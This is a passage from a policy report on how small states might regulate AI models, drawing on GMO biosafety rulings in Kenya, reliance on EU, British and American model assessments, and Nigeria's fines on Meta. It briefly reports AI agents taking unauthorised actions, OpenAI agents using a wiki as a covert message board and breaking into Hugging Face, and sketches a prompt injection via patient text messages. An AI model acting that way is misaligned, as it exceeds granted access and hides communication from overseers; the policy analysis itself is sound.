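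Farmers' groups, lawyers and others challenged the Cabinet's decision in at least four petitions. In December 2022, the High Court suspended the change until it could hear expert witnesses on health and the environment.

Kenya's Environment and Land Court ruled first. In October 2023, in *Law Society of Kenya v Attorney General & 3 others* (2023), it dismissed a petition from the country's lawyers' association. The judge found Kenya's biosafety laws and institutions robust. He didn't decide whether modified maize was safe, because no one had asked him to, but he held that the research organisation needed an environmental licence before planting. He noted that the public hadn't been consulted before the 2012 ban either.

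In November 2024, the High Court threw out the remaining petitions because the environment court had already dealt with the issue, so the expert witnesses were never heard. On 7 March 2025, the Court of Appeal stopped any further steps towards imports until it could decide whether the High Court was right. The judges thought it worth waiting "a couple of months" for an urgent appeal. Fifteen months later, *FAIRS Country Report Annual* (Gitonga, 2026), a US Department of Agriculture guide for American exporters, reported that Kenya was still enforcing its ban on all genetically engineered imports.

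Kenya's ban on importing genetically modified maize has become expensive. After drought ruined the 2026 harvest, the country may need to import about two million tonnes of maize, half its annual requirement. Kenyans eat white maize, which few countries grow in quantity. The South African economist Wandile Sihlobo writes in his allAfrica column *Drought-Hit Kenya Should Lift Ban On GMO Maize Imports* (2026) that South Africa has more than three million tonnes to export. But about 80 percent of South African maize is genetically modified, according to Freight News' *Lifting ban on GM maize imports prudent for Kenya*.

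### Whether weak capacity made these countries too cautious

An inability to assess genetically modified organisms explains Zambia's 2002 ban fairly well, but it doesn't explain Kenya's. Kenya's Cabinet bypassed the existing Biosafety Authority, and the later delays came from judges arguing about which court should hear the case. The Authority can also make fine distinctions. In May 2026, it ruled that bananas edited to resist a bacterial disease were not genetically modified organisms because they contained no foreign genetic material, according to CGIAR's *Kenya Clears Path for Field Trials of Gene-Edited Banana* (2026).

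Rich countries are often cautious too. Leny (2026), in *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs*, points out that several EU countries have opted out of growing modified crops that the EU had approved. These countries don't lack scientists, and differences in politics, farming and trade probably explain as much of the caution as differences in capacity do.

Capacity may matter indirectly, through trust. If people don't believe the regulator can check a company's claims, its approval won't reassure them. Kenya's government weakened that trust by withholding the task force's report, which it could have published at almost no cost and without a laboratory.

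A lawyer quoted in Nation's *Activists praise court ruling against GMOs, call for alternative farming methods* said the ban should stay until Kenya has enough information to show that modified foods aren't a danger to public health. If a country can't check a claim and a mistake would be permanent, it makes sense to wait. The Court of Appeal relied on this reasoning. The government's side hadn't disputed that modified organisms, once introduced, are extremely difficult to remove because they reproduce and crossbreed with other varieties.

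The argument is much stronger for planting modified crops than for eating them. Flour can't crossbreed, and Kenya could stop buying it the following month. Leny reports that the major international scientific and regulatory bodies generally consider the modified foods now authorised to be safe, although a minority of researchers disagree. Kenya could have allowed milled maize during the drought and kept the restrictions on planting, but the court's order covers both.

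Waiting is also justified only if it produces information that could change the decision. Another year of delay is worthwhile if the harm it might prevent, multiplied by the chance that the year's work will change the decision, exceeds the country's losses from waiting that year. A field trial or a published review raises that chance. Kenya shelved a finished report for eight years, and its courts never heard the experts, so most of the delay did little to resolve the original question.

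The precautionary principle also gives regulators no test for when to stop waiting. The Environment and Land Court found that Kenya's permits and assessments satisfied the principle, while the Court of Appeal used it to keep imports out. An AI law that only instructs officials to be cautious would invite the same dispute. An AI law should state what evidence would lift a restriction, who must produce it and by when.

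### West Africa's shared rules and the question of funders

Seeds cross land borders easily. Nigeria approved an insect-resistant cowpea in 2019, and a trader can carry a sack of it into Niger without passing a customs post. Countries in the region therefore have a strong reason to agree on shared rules, and the Protocol lets them as long as those rules protect at least as well as its own.

In 2020, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted a biosafety regulation that gives its members a common framework for handling modified organisms. ECOWAS had worked on the regulation with the region's monetary union and a body that deals with drought and food security. The members started from very different positions. Nigeria has a specialised agency and has approved several modified crops, while some of its neighbours have never decided whether to approve one.

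The arrangement weakened in January 2025, when Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS. Burkina Faso had some of the region's most useful experience, because its farmers grew modified cotton commercially from 2008 until about 2016. They stopped largely because the fibres were too short and sold for less, a problem that a biosafety assessment would not normally look for. A regional AI body could also lose members, so each country should keep copies of the shared tests and reports, and the right to use them after leaving.

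Regulators also share advice. The African Biosafety Network of Expertise, which belongs to the African Union's development agency, trains officials and answers their technical questions. For an authority with one biologist, a quick answer about an unfamiliar gene could be more useful than another workshop on drafting laws.

The Gates Foundation provided most of the network's early funding and also paid for the development of modified crops. Critics, notably the African Centre for Biodiversity in South Africa, argue that such funding pushes regulators towards approval. Supporters reply that the network gives scientific advice and leaves decisions to governments, and that few others offered to fund the network.

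The funding creates a conflict of interest, though it doesn't show that any particular piece of advice was wrong. The foundation has also supported the African Agricultural Technology Foundation, one of the two applicants for MON 810 maize in Kenya, so the same donor has helped both an applicant and an adviser to the officials who judge such applications. Refusing the money would leave many regulators without advice. It would be better for the network to publish its advice and its funders, and for regulators to get a second opinion on any product whose developer shares a funder with the network. AI offices will need similar rules if developers offer them free training, computing credits or seconded engineers.

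### What could carry over to AI models

The Clearing-House would be the easiest part to copy. Countries could post their decisions on AI models, summaries of their tests and a contact for questions without any developer's consent. If Kenya's institute found that one version of a model helped with fraud in Kiswahili, officials in Tanzania could read about it within 15 days under the limit the Protocol sets for decisions on grain. Each entry would need to identify the exact version of the model, and someone would need to follow up with governments that post nothing.

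A duty of accuracy imposed by the developer's home country would also work without border controls. If American or Chinese law required developers to give foreign regulators accurate information, a ministry in Maputo could put more trust in a safety report it could not verify. The Protocol's history suggests that such a duty will be hard to get, because the United States, the largest producer of modified crops, stayed outside the treaty and is also home to most frontier developers.

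The Protocol's notification procedure would need some changes to work for AI models. It applies to the first shipment of an organism, but a developer may update a model many times a year, and notices of every small change would overwhelm a small office. A sensible rule would cover new models and any update that substantially changes a model's abilities or safeguards, and let developers release minor updates at the same time as they give notice. The Protocol already lets an importing country choose this simplified procedure for particular organisms.

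The remaining powers depend mostly on being able to stop a product. A seed company pays for a risk assessment because it can't lawfully ship without a decision, and if Mozambique doesn't reply, it is protected only while the seed is still in Brazil. Kenya's system relies heavily on its ports. allAfrica's *NBA Tightens GMO Import Rules, Requires Mandatory Clearance* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Biosafety Authority told customs officers and plant inspectors to make sure it had cleared modified imports before their release, and identified the relevant products by their customs codes.

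An AI model has no customs code. If a ministry never answers a developer's notification, people can still use a chatbot hosted abroad, because only text crosses the border. An open-weight model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so it fits on a memory stick.

Governments control some other points of entry. A health ministry can forbid public hospitals to use a model until an official has approved it in writing, and a central bank can impose the same rule on the banks it licenses. There, the lack of a reply would again count as a refusal, and the supplier would have a reason to pay for tests in local languages. The rule wouldn't apply to a student using the same model at home.

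The court's argument about permanence applies much more strongly to open-weight models than to hosted ones. A developer can withdraw a hosted model from every country within hours, so a ministry that allows one may still be able to reverse its decision if the developer cooperates. Open-weight models are more like seed, because once people have copied the file, no authority can collect all the copies. Careful assessment before release is therefore much more important for these models, but the release usually happens abroad, on a website that anyone can reach, and a small importing country has no say in it.

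## Relying on European, British and American assessments of AI models

Zambia could approve lenacapavir in 12 working days because European regulators had already judged the drug and written down their reasons. No authority in Europe, Britain or the United States makes a comparable judgement about frontier models. Developers generally release them without anyone's approval, though officials examine some of them before or after release. A ministry elsewhere can still use those officials' findings, as long as it doesn't treat a test result, or the lack of one, as approval.

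### Who assesses frontier models, and with what powers

The European Commission's AI Office has by far the strongest powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets them out article by article. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model, or hire someone to do so, and demand the access needed. Under Article 93, it can order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers and for refusing access. An order normally follows a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.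 However, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only if it has serious concerns about a systemic risk "at Union level", so harm that occurred only in Malawi wouldn't be enough.

Much of what the Office knows about a model comes from its developer. The Code of Practice, released by the Commission in July 2025, is a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signatories assess four risks in particular: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. They decide whether the risks are acceptable and send the Office a report on the model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories do this before release and again before significant updates. The Office can object to a release, but the developer decides whether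 to go ahead.

The Office has started to use its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. These questions are not findings, and the Office has few people to pursue them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

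The UK AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities and studies how agents behave. Schwab and colleagues group it with the institutes of Japan and Canada, which do the testing themselves while developers take part by agreement. The British institute publishes some of its findings, including an account of unauthorised actions that agents took in its tests. It can't compel changes, and a developer that dislikes its reports can stop submitting models.

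The American institute has become less useful to outsiders. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In August, Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) described a voluntary White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The government had not published the framework a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so a foreign official couldn't find out what counted as a failure.

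Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research publish reports on some of the models they test, but they have no legal powers.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it publishes | Can it compel changes? | Can it share confidential results abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Developers' reports; it can also test models | A list of models with systemic risk, but not necessarily its evaluations | Yes, within the EU | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |
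| UK institute | Dangerous abilities, safeguards, agents' behaviour | Selected findings | No | Probably only if the developer agrees |
| US centre | Safety of new models | No research at present | No, though its parent department can restrict exports | No public procedure |
| Private evaluators | Whatever the developer or client agrees to | Selected reports | No | Only as their contracts allow |

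Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information, including assessment results, with regulators outside the EU if they have signed an arrangement that protects it adequately. No small state is publicly known to have signed one for AI.

### An American order that switched off two models

A US order that led Anthropic to disable two frontier models in June 2026 shows how little a foreign ministry may learn from such a decision. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't easily separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, Kahn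 reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that the company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A hospital abroad that used Fable 5 would have lost access overnight without learning whether the model had put any patients at risk. The order was also meant to keep foreigners from using the models, which is a different aim from protecting foreigners from harm.

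### How far the conditions for medicines reliance hold

When a regulator relies on another regulator's assessment of a medicine, it starts with a formal decision about that particular product. For AI models, the only comparable decisions would be those against a model, such as a European recall. A ministry can sensibly act on a recall, but it should be much more cautious about concluding that a model is safe because nobody has recalled it.

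Suppose, using invented figures, that one model in ten has a serious defect. An authority examines a third of all models and finds the defect in 60 percent of the defective ones it examines, so it catches a fifth of all defective models. If it has taken no action against a particular model, the chance that the model is defective falls only from 10 percent to about 8 percent. If the authority examined every model and caught 90 percent of the defective ones, as a good medicines agency might, the chance would fall to about 1 percent.

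A country can therefore reasonably adopt foreign recalls without doing its own assessment, but not foreign approvals. A health minister could order in advance that public hospitals suspend use of any model on the day the EU recalls it for safety reasons. Officials could then read the EU's reasons and lift the suspension if the problem didn't apply locally.

An agency that relies on someone else's assessment also needs the assessor's report. Developers publish long accounts of their own tests, but these are closer to a drug company's dossier than to a regulator's assessment of it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complain that Europe's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar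 case in the United States for relying on "verifiable evidence" rather than faith in institutions.

A bigger problem is that models can change after they are assessed. A drug company has to tell regulators about changes to an approved tablet, but an AI developer may change a hosted model every few weeks. The Code requires a new risk process only for significant updates, and the developer is the first to judge which updates are significant.

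Officials also need proof that the local product is the one the foreign authority assessed. This is easier to get for an open-weight model than for a drug, because a short calculation shows whether the file is identical to the published one. For a hosted model, officials have to trust the developer's version number. Cornelißen notes that even in Europe, the Commission wouldn't say which versions of the models were available there.

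Article 78 allows confidential exchange, but nobody has a duty to warn a small state when something goes wrong. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission then said it had received an incident report but did not say when, although, by Cornelißen's account, OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post about an earlier break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI platform Hugging Face. Malawi would probably learn of such incidents later than the EU does.

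### A model tested in Britain and used in Malawi

Suppose Malawi's health ministry wants an assistant that answers nurses' questions in Chichewa. A supplier offers one built on a hosted model that the British institute tested in March. The institute has agreed to let two Malawian officials read its report.

| | Tested in Britain | Offered in Malawi | What the ministry should do |
|---|---|---|---|
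| Version | March | October | Get a list of changes from the developer |
| Instructions | The developer's defaults | Two pages by the supplier, including "always give the nurse an answer" | Read them and test with them in place |
| Connected tools | Simulated ones | Patient records and text messages | Test with invented records |
| Language | English | Chichewa, often mixed with English | Ask nurses to mark the answers |

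Some of the British findings would still hold. If the institute found that the March version could help a skilled attacker break into a network, the October version probably can too, and instructing it in Chichewa won't remove that ability. The ministry could never have run that test itself, so the report gives it information it would otherwise lack.

A finding that the model reliably refused dangerous requests is much weaker evidence about the Malawian product. The supplier's instruction to always give an answer could undo some refusals, and safeguards that work in English may fail in Chichewa. The British test may also not have covered the risks of giving the assistant access to patient records. A patient could text it a message containing a hidden command, and it might reply with somebody else's HIV status.

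The ministry could put the same 300 questions to the assistant in English and in Chichewa. Nurses would need 40 hours to mark all 600 answers at four minutes each. If they found 12 unsafe answers in English and 33 in Chichewa, the rates would be 4 and 11 percent, too large a difference to be due to chance. Even if they found none among the 300 answers in one language, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, which would mean 20 unsafe answers a day if nurses asked 2,000 questions a day.

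A reasonable decision would be to allow the October version in one district, in English, without the messaging tool. The supplier would have to give 30 days' notice before changing the version. An official could also ask the same 50 questions each week, because a sudden change in the answers may reveal an unannounced update.

### Whether EU rules protect people elsewhere

A country might not need reports or agreements if the EU's rules already made models safer everywhere. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) distinguishes two ways EU rules spread. Other governments may copy them (the de jure Brussels effect), or companies may follow them worldwide because one product for all markets is simpler (the de facto effect). In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected the de facto effect to be especially likely among large American companies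 with systems that the EU AI Act calls high-risk.

Christoph (2026), whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, doubts that the EU's AI rules will change what companies do elsewhere, as its data protection law did. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with that law, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the risk assessments and disclosures only to European customers. The extra paperwork is cheap compared with training the model. Christoph allows for an exception if the EU requires changes to frontier models themselves and specifies those changes early enough.

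Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the Code of Practice sets a global minimum for the companies that sign it. Its safety measures act on the model itself, so a developer could confine them to Europe only by building a different model for each market.

Iradukunda is probably right about protections that developers train into a model. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, nurses in Malawi get the same model. But many safeguards are outside the model, such as filters that block certain answers and checks on who opens an account, and a company can switch these on in one country and off in another. People outside Europe who use the same model also don't get European users' rights to information. The Code doesn't cover developers that haven't signed it and don't sell in Europe.

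Outsiders may be able to use the EU's complaint tool. According to Gao, any person or organisation can report a suspected breach that falls under the AI Office's authority. A Malawian hospital could therefore try sending evidence that a developer had misdescribed its model, although the Office would have to agree that this breached EU law. Iradukunda also proposes that countries keep their own databases of serious incidents, sorted by the Code's categories of harm, and share them with the Office.

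Governments have been slower to copy the Act than its drafters hoped. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the main imitator and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. That count seems low given Kenya's bill and Vietnam's law, although neither adopted the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* argues that the EU can't expect its law to serve as a model unless the law is good. For a country with few officials, the law also has to be workable without the AI Office's staff.

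### Leicht's case for governing deployment

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks countries without frontier developers should stop trying to influence how others build models. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht accepts that developers can't easily build a separate product for Europe, so rules on entering the European market effectively govern development. Leicht also calls the Code's safety chapter a very effective tool, but sees enforcement as the problem, because American developers can call on the US government to resist rules that really burden them. Leicht also thinks foreign rules for technology companies spread best when they attract little attention from politicians, and AI now attracts a great deal.

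Leicht argues that these countries should instead spend their effort on deployment, by defending against criminals who use AI and building an economy that gains from the technology. They can't tax American developers to support workers who lose their jobs. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that the race these countries can win is to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies.

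The Commission made its formal requests and talked of recalls months after Leicht wrote. These actions weaken Leicht's prediction a little, but answering questions is a much smaller burden for a developer than withdrawing a model would be. The prediction won't be tested until the Commission issues an order that a large American company wants to fight.

Schwab and colleagues reply that most countries in their sample already do what Leicht recommends, since the great majority of their provisions concern procurement, public administration, platforms and banks. That shows the advice is practical, but not that it is enough. They also argue that a country can attach consequences to test results without waiting for a treaty. Kenya, for example, could bar public hospitals from using a model that failed a test by the country's own institute. This fits Leicht's focus on deployment and doesn't require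 power over the developer.

The two approaches also depend on each other. An official deciding whether nurses may use a model needs to know something about it, and some of that information can come only from people with access to the developer. Oladimeji, replying to Leicht from Nigeria on an online forum, points out that Leicht's argument assumes functioning institutions, technical capacity and some economic weight. This is a fair warning about how much Nigeria or Malawi could do alone, but it is less of a reason to start by regulating developers, because doing that from abroad takes even more of all three.

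### When the reference state hosts the developer

Medicines agencies also assess companies from their own countries, and other countries still rely on their assessments, partly because each agency's own population takes the same drugs. Similarly, Americans use the same frontier models as everyone else, so the US government has good reason to look for faults that would harm Americans. It has much less reason to look for faults that appear only when people use the models in Chichewa.

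The American centre's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. This doesn't prove that anyone changed a result. But the administration has an interest in American companies' success, and outsiders can't check the centre's work while none of it is published.

Britain has a milder conflict of interest. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the British institute depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. The EU has reason to avoid a trade dispute with Washington. Private evaluators may depend on developers for both access and income. A ministry that relies on these assessments also has a conflict if the officials who assess a model work for the minister who has promised to introduce it.

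A ministry can reduce these problems by using two assessments from bodies with different interests, such as a British test and a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency. The agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. The ministry should also ask whether the reference state lets its own hospitals use the same version for the same purpose and, if not, find out why.

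### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is one of two international initiatives that could make the missing information easier to get. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

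The alerts would be the most useful part for Malawi, if it received them. Alerts sent only to signatories would not help most importing countries. France or Canada could fix this at little expense by forwarding them to a published list of contacts in other governments.

The Manchester Compact is still a proposal. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said on 30 November that Britain would seek it during its 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Few small states have a seat in the G20, but the African Union has one and could ask for the independent checks to produce reports that countries outside the group may read. A promise to test models is of little use to a ministry that never sees the results.

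### Minimum terms for a reliance agreement

A small state doesn't have to wait for either initiative. The following terms would suit an agreement between a reference authority, such as the British institute, and a relying authority, such as Malawi's health ministry. The time limits are suggestions.

1. Each report identifies the exact version, settings and safeguards that the testers examined, and the risks and languages they left out.
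2. Named officials of the relying authority can read the full report within 14 days of its completion, after signing a confidentiality undertaking. The report includes failed tests, the number of attempts, and how much time and access the testers had.
3. The developer consents in writing to this sharing. The relying state makes consent a condition of selling the model to its public bodies.
4. The developer states whether the local version is the one that the testers examined, and lists every difference in the model, its safeguards and its default instructions.
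5. The reference authority passes on any restriction, recall or serious new finding within 24 hours, with its reasons. The developer reports serious incidents within 72 hours and gives notice of significant updates before they take effect.
6. The testers answer the relying authority's written questions within ten working days.
7. Both authorities disclose who paid for the assessment, any ties to the developer, and any attempt by a government or company to influence the findings.
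8. Reliance on a report lapses after six months, or earlier if the model changes significantly, unless the reference authority confirms that the findings still hold.
9. The relying authority sends back its own test results and incident reports, and keeps the rights to its tests.
10. The relying authority makes and publishes its own decision. It never treats a lack of action abroad as approval, and it can stop public bodies from using the model at any time.

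Britain could probably offer most of this soonest, because its institute already holds test results and would mainly need the developers' consent. Article 78 gives the AI Office a legal route, but its 36 evaluators may have little time for Malawi's questions, so the office might prefer one agreement with a regional group. An agreement with the American centre would be of little use until the centre resumes publishing or shares its reports in confidence. If no reference authority will sign, a ministry can still include the developer's duties from terms 4 and 5 in its contract with the supplier. The supplier would then have to get the same promises from the developer before the sale.

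## Enforcement against foreign companies: Nigeria's fines on Meta and the blocks on Grok

Most of those terms depend on a developer's consent, so a government that wants to impose them needs a way to penalize refusal. Nigeria has tried fines against Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and its largest case has lasted more than five years. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia tried a faster method and blocked access to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

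### The WhatsApp case

WhatsApp's new privacy policy took effect in May 2021, and Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) suspected that Nigerians had no real choice about accepting it. The FCCPC's *Investigation into Possible Violations of the Rights of Nigerian Consumers* (2023), which it wrote with the country's data protection commission, lists the letters and meetings that followed.

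The FCCPC sent Meta its preliminary findings in June 2021 and asked the company to show why they were wrong. Meta's in-house lawyers replied in July, and its outside lawyers then called the intervention unwarranted. The two sides exchanged letters until October. They met in March 2022, and Meta sent a longer defence on 1 April. The next dated step came more than thirteen months later, when the FCCPC commissioned a private firm, Codextel, to survey the market for messaging apps, with a planned sample of 50,000 people. The investigation closed in November 2023.

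The FCCPC concluded that WhatsApp had pressured people into accepting the policy. Users who hadn't accepted it saw pop-ups more and more often, and eventually the back arrow disappeared, leaving only an "update" button. The FCCPC also found that Meta treated Nigerians worse than Europeans, because it used different policies for the two groups although their data protection rules were similar.

Officials could establish most of this without access to Meta's internal information. They could read both policies, and anyone with a phone could photograph the pop-ups. They had to ask Meta where it stored Nigerians' data, and the company answered within two weeks. An official who wants to know whether a model can help design a pathogen has no similarly visible evidence to collect.

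Meta proposed remedies in April 2024, but the FCCPC judged them inadequate, according to ARTICLE 19's *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024). In July it fined Meta and WhatsApp $220 million and ordered them to change their practices. The companies appealed to Nigeria's Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal, which ruled on 25 April 2025. FCCPC's *Violations* (2025) reports that the tribunal upheld the fine, added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation and set aside one of the orders because it lacked a sufficient legal basis. Onyekachi's *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 Million fine* (2025) reported on the day of the ruling that the companies had 60 days to pay.

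Meta responded by warning that it might have to leave Nigeria. FCCPC's *Quitting Nigeria Does Not Absolve Meta of Liability* (2025) called this an attempt to pressure the regulator and added that Meta had faced larger penalties in Texas and the EU without threatening to leave. The claim about the EU isn't quite right, because Meta's annual report for 2021 warned investors that the company might be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe if it couldn't move data to the United States. WhatsApp stayed in Nigeria, but the dispute continued. In September 2026, nearly fifteen months after the payment deadline, Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026) reported that the company was negotiating an out-of-court settlement.

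### Why Nigeria could bring the case, and what it cost in time

The FCCPC relied on existing Nigerian laws, a 2018 competition and consumer Act and a 2019 data protection regulation. The Act covers anyone who supplies services "into, or within Nigeria", so Meta couldn't avoid it by keeping its offices elsewhere. Other countries could copy that phrase into an AI law. In Kenya's bill, it would settle the doubt about whether the bill reached foreign developers, at least for those that sell directly to Kenyans.

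Nigeria also had a tribunal that could hear a complicated appeal, and the tribunal upheld the regulator's procedure. Meta argued that it hadn't received a fair hearing, but the tribunal found that the FCCPC had given the company ample opportunity to respond through their slow exchange of letters.

Nigeria's advertising regulator did much worse. Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* reports that in June 2026 the Federal High Court struck down the regulator's 60 billion naira sanction. The judge held that the regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing. So a small office with one lawyer should probably bring one careful case instead of three quick ones.

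The size of the market also mattered, because Meta has more than 60 million users in Nigeria and leaving would be a serious loss. But the FCCPC's own survey found that WhatsApp was the most widely used messaging app in every state. This dominance helped the FCCPC's legal case, but it also made Meta's warning frightening, because many Nigerians run their businesses on the app.

The FCCPC took 38 months to reach a fine, and the tribunal ruled almost four years after the investigation began. Delay saves a company money: at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a $220 million fine due in five years costs about $137 million today. Delay also makes the decision less useful. When the investigation began in May 2021, the best-known large language model was GPT-3, and a ruling about it in 2025 would have protected almost nobody.

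A partial remedy is to have companies deposit the fine while they appeal, since a company that has already handed over the money gains much less from a long appeal. In an Indian appeal over the same WhatsApp policy, the Supreme Court of India (2026) noted in February that Meta had deposited the competition authority's penalty of about 2.13 billion rupees, and ordered that nobody withdraw the money for now. A small country could require such a deposit by law and let a judge reduce it for companies that can't afford it.

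### The data protection settlement

Nigeria's data protection commission also had a case against Meta, mainly about how the company used personal data to target advertising. It opened the investigation in September 2023 and issued its orders in February 2025, with a penalty of $32.8 million, or about 55 cents for each of the 60 million people whose data was at issue. Meta went to the Federal High Court, which refused to suspend the orders while it heard the case. On 30 October 2025 the two sides signed a settlement, and four days later the court made it a judgment.

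The public didn't learn the settlement's terms until the newspaper Premium Times obtained certified copies. *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (allAfrica, 2026) carries the newspaper's comparison of the settlement with the original orders. The commission had ordered Meta to get "express, specific and unambiguous consent" before using people's information for behavioural advertising, but in the settlement Meta promised only to rely on "an appropriate lawful basis". The settlement also replaced a ban on moving data abroad without approval with a promise of "safeguards", and dropped an order about collecting data on non-users of Meta's services. Meta admitted nothing, and the commission gave up the right to bring new proceedings over the same matters.

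The commission disputes that it gave the money away. Its spokesperson, Itunu Dosekun, says in BusinessDay's *Meta penalty slashed as Nigeria opts for reform over revenue* that Meta paid part of the penalty to the government and that joint projects account for the rest. These projects include privacy campaigns on Facebook and translations of the data protection law into local languages. *NDPC, Meta Launch Data Protection Initiative in Nigeria after $32.8m Settlement* (Onyemachi, 2026) reported another such programme in June. But the commission hasn't disclosed how much Meta paid, according to TheNigeriaLawyer, and an association of privacy lawyers has threatened to sue over the settlement. Premium Times reports that the only payment in the certified terms is for the commission's lawyers. The commission's account is hard to accept unless it publishes the amount Meta paid.

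Nigeria's settlement with Meta looks like a poor deal, even though translating the law is useful and settling can be better than another three years in court. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times that Nigerian law already required most of what Meta promised. The secrecy made the deal worse because other African regulators couldn't learn what Meta was willing to concede.

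The question of consent soon returned to court. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September a Lagos judge rejected Meta's contract with its users as a legal basis for profiling them, and gave the company eight weeks to comply. The ruling was much more specific on that point than the settlement the regulator had signed.

Press Council's *Meta threatens to exit Nigeria after $290m fine for 'violations'* reports a figure that matches the sum of Nigeria's three penalties against Meta. By September 2026, only the largest penalty still stood.

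| Penalty | Regulator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $220 million | Competition and consumer protection | The tribunal upheld it; Meta is negotiating |
| $32.8 million | Data protection | The regulator set it aside in a settlement, but says Meta paid part |
| 60 billion naira | Advertising | A court struck it down |

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Around the start of 2026, people on Musk's social network X were using Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexual images. Indonesia restricted access to Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. They were the first countries to block it, according to *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). As of 12 January, xAI had done little to stop the images (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*).

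Indonesia and Malaysia didn't need an AI law to block Grok because they already had general powers over online content. Indonesia's communications ministry can order blocks under a 2020 regulation on online services. Malaysia's communications regulator administers a 1998 Act that makes sending obscene material an offence. Neither government needed power over xAI itself, because local internet providers carry out the blocks and depend on local licences.

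Malaysia restored access to Grok after nearly two weeks, and Indonesia did so by 1 February, about three weeks after its block began. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that X had introduced what Alexander Sabar, an Indonesian official, called "layered" measures against misuse, which the ministry would keep checking. Sabar said the company's commitment was "not the end of the supervision process", in a statement that Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (2026) republished. The ministry can at least repeat its test with little effort, by asking Grok for the prohibited images.

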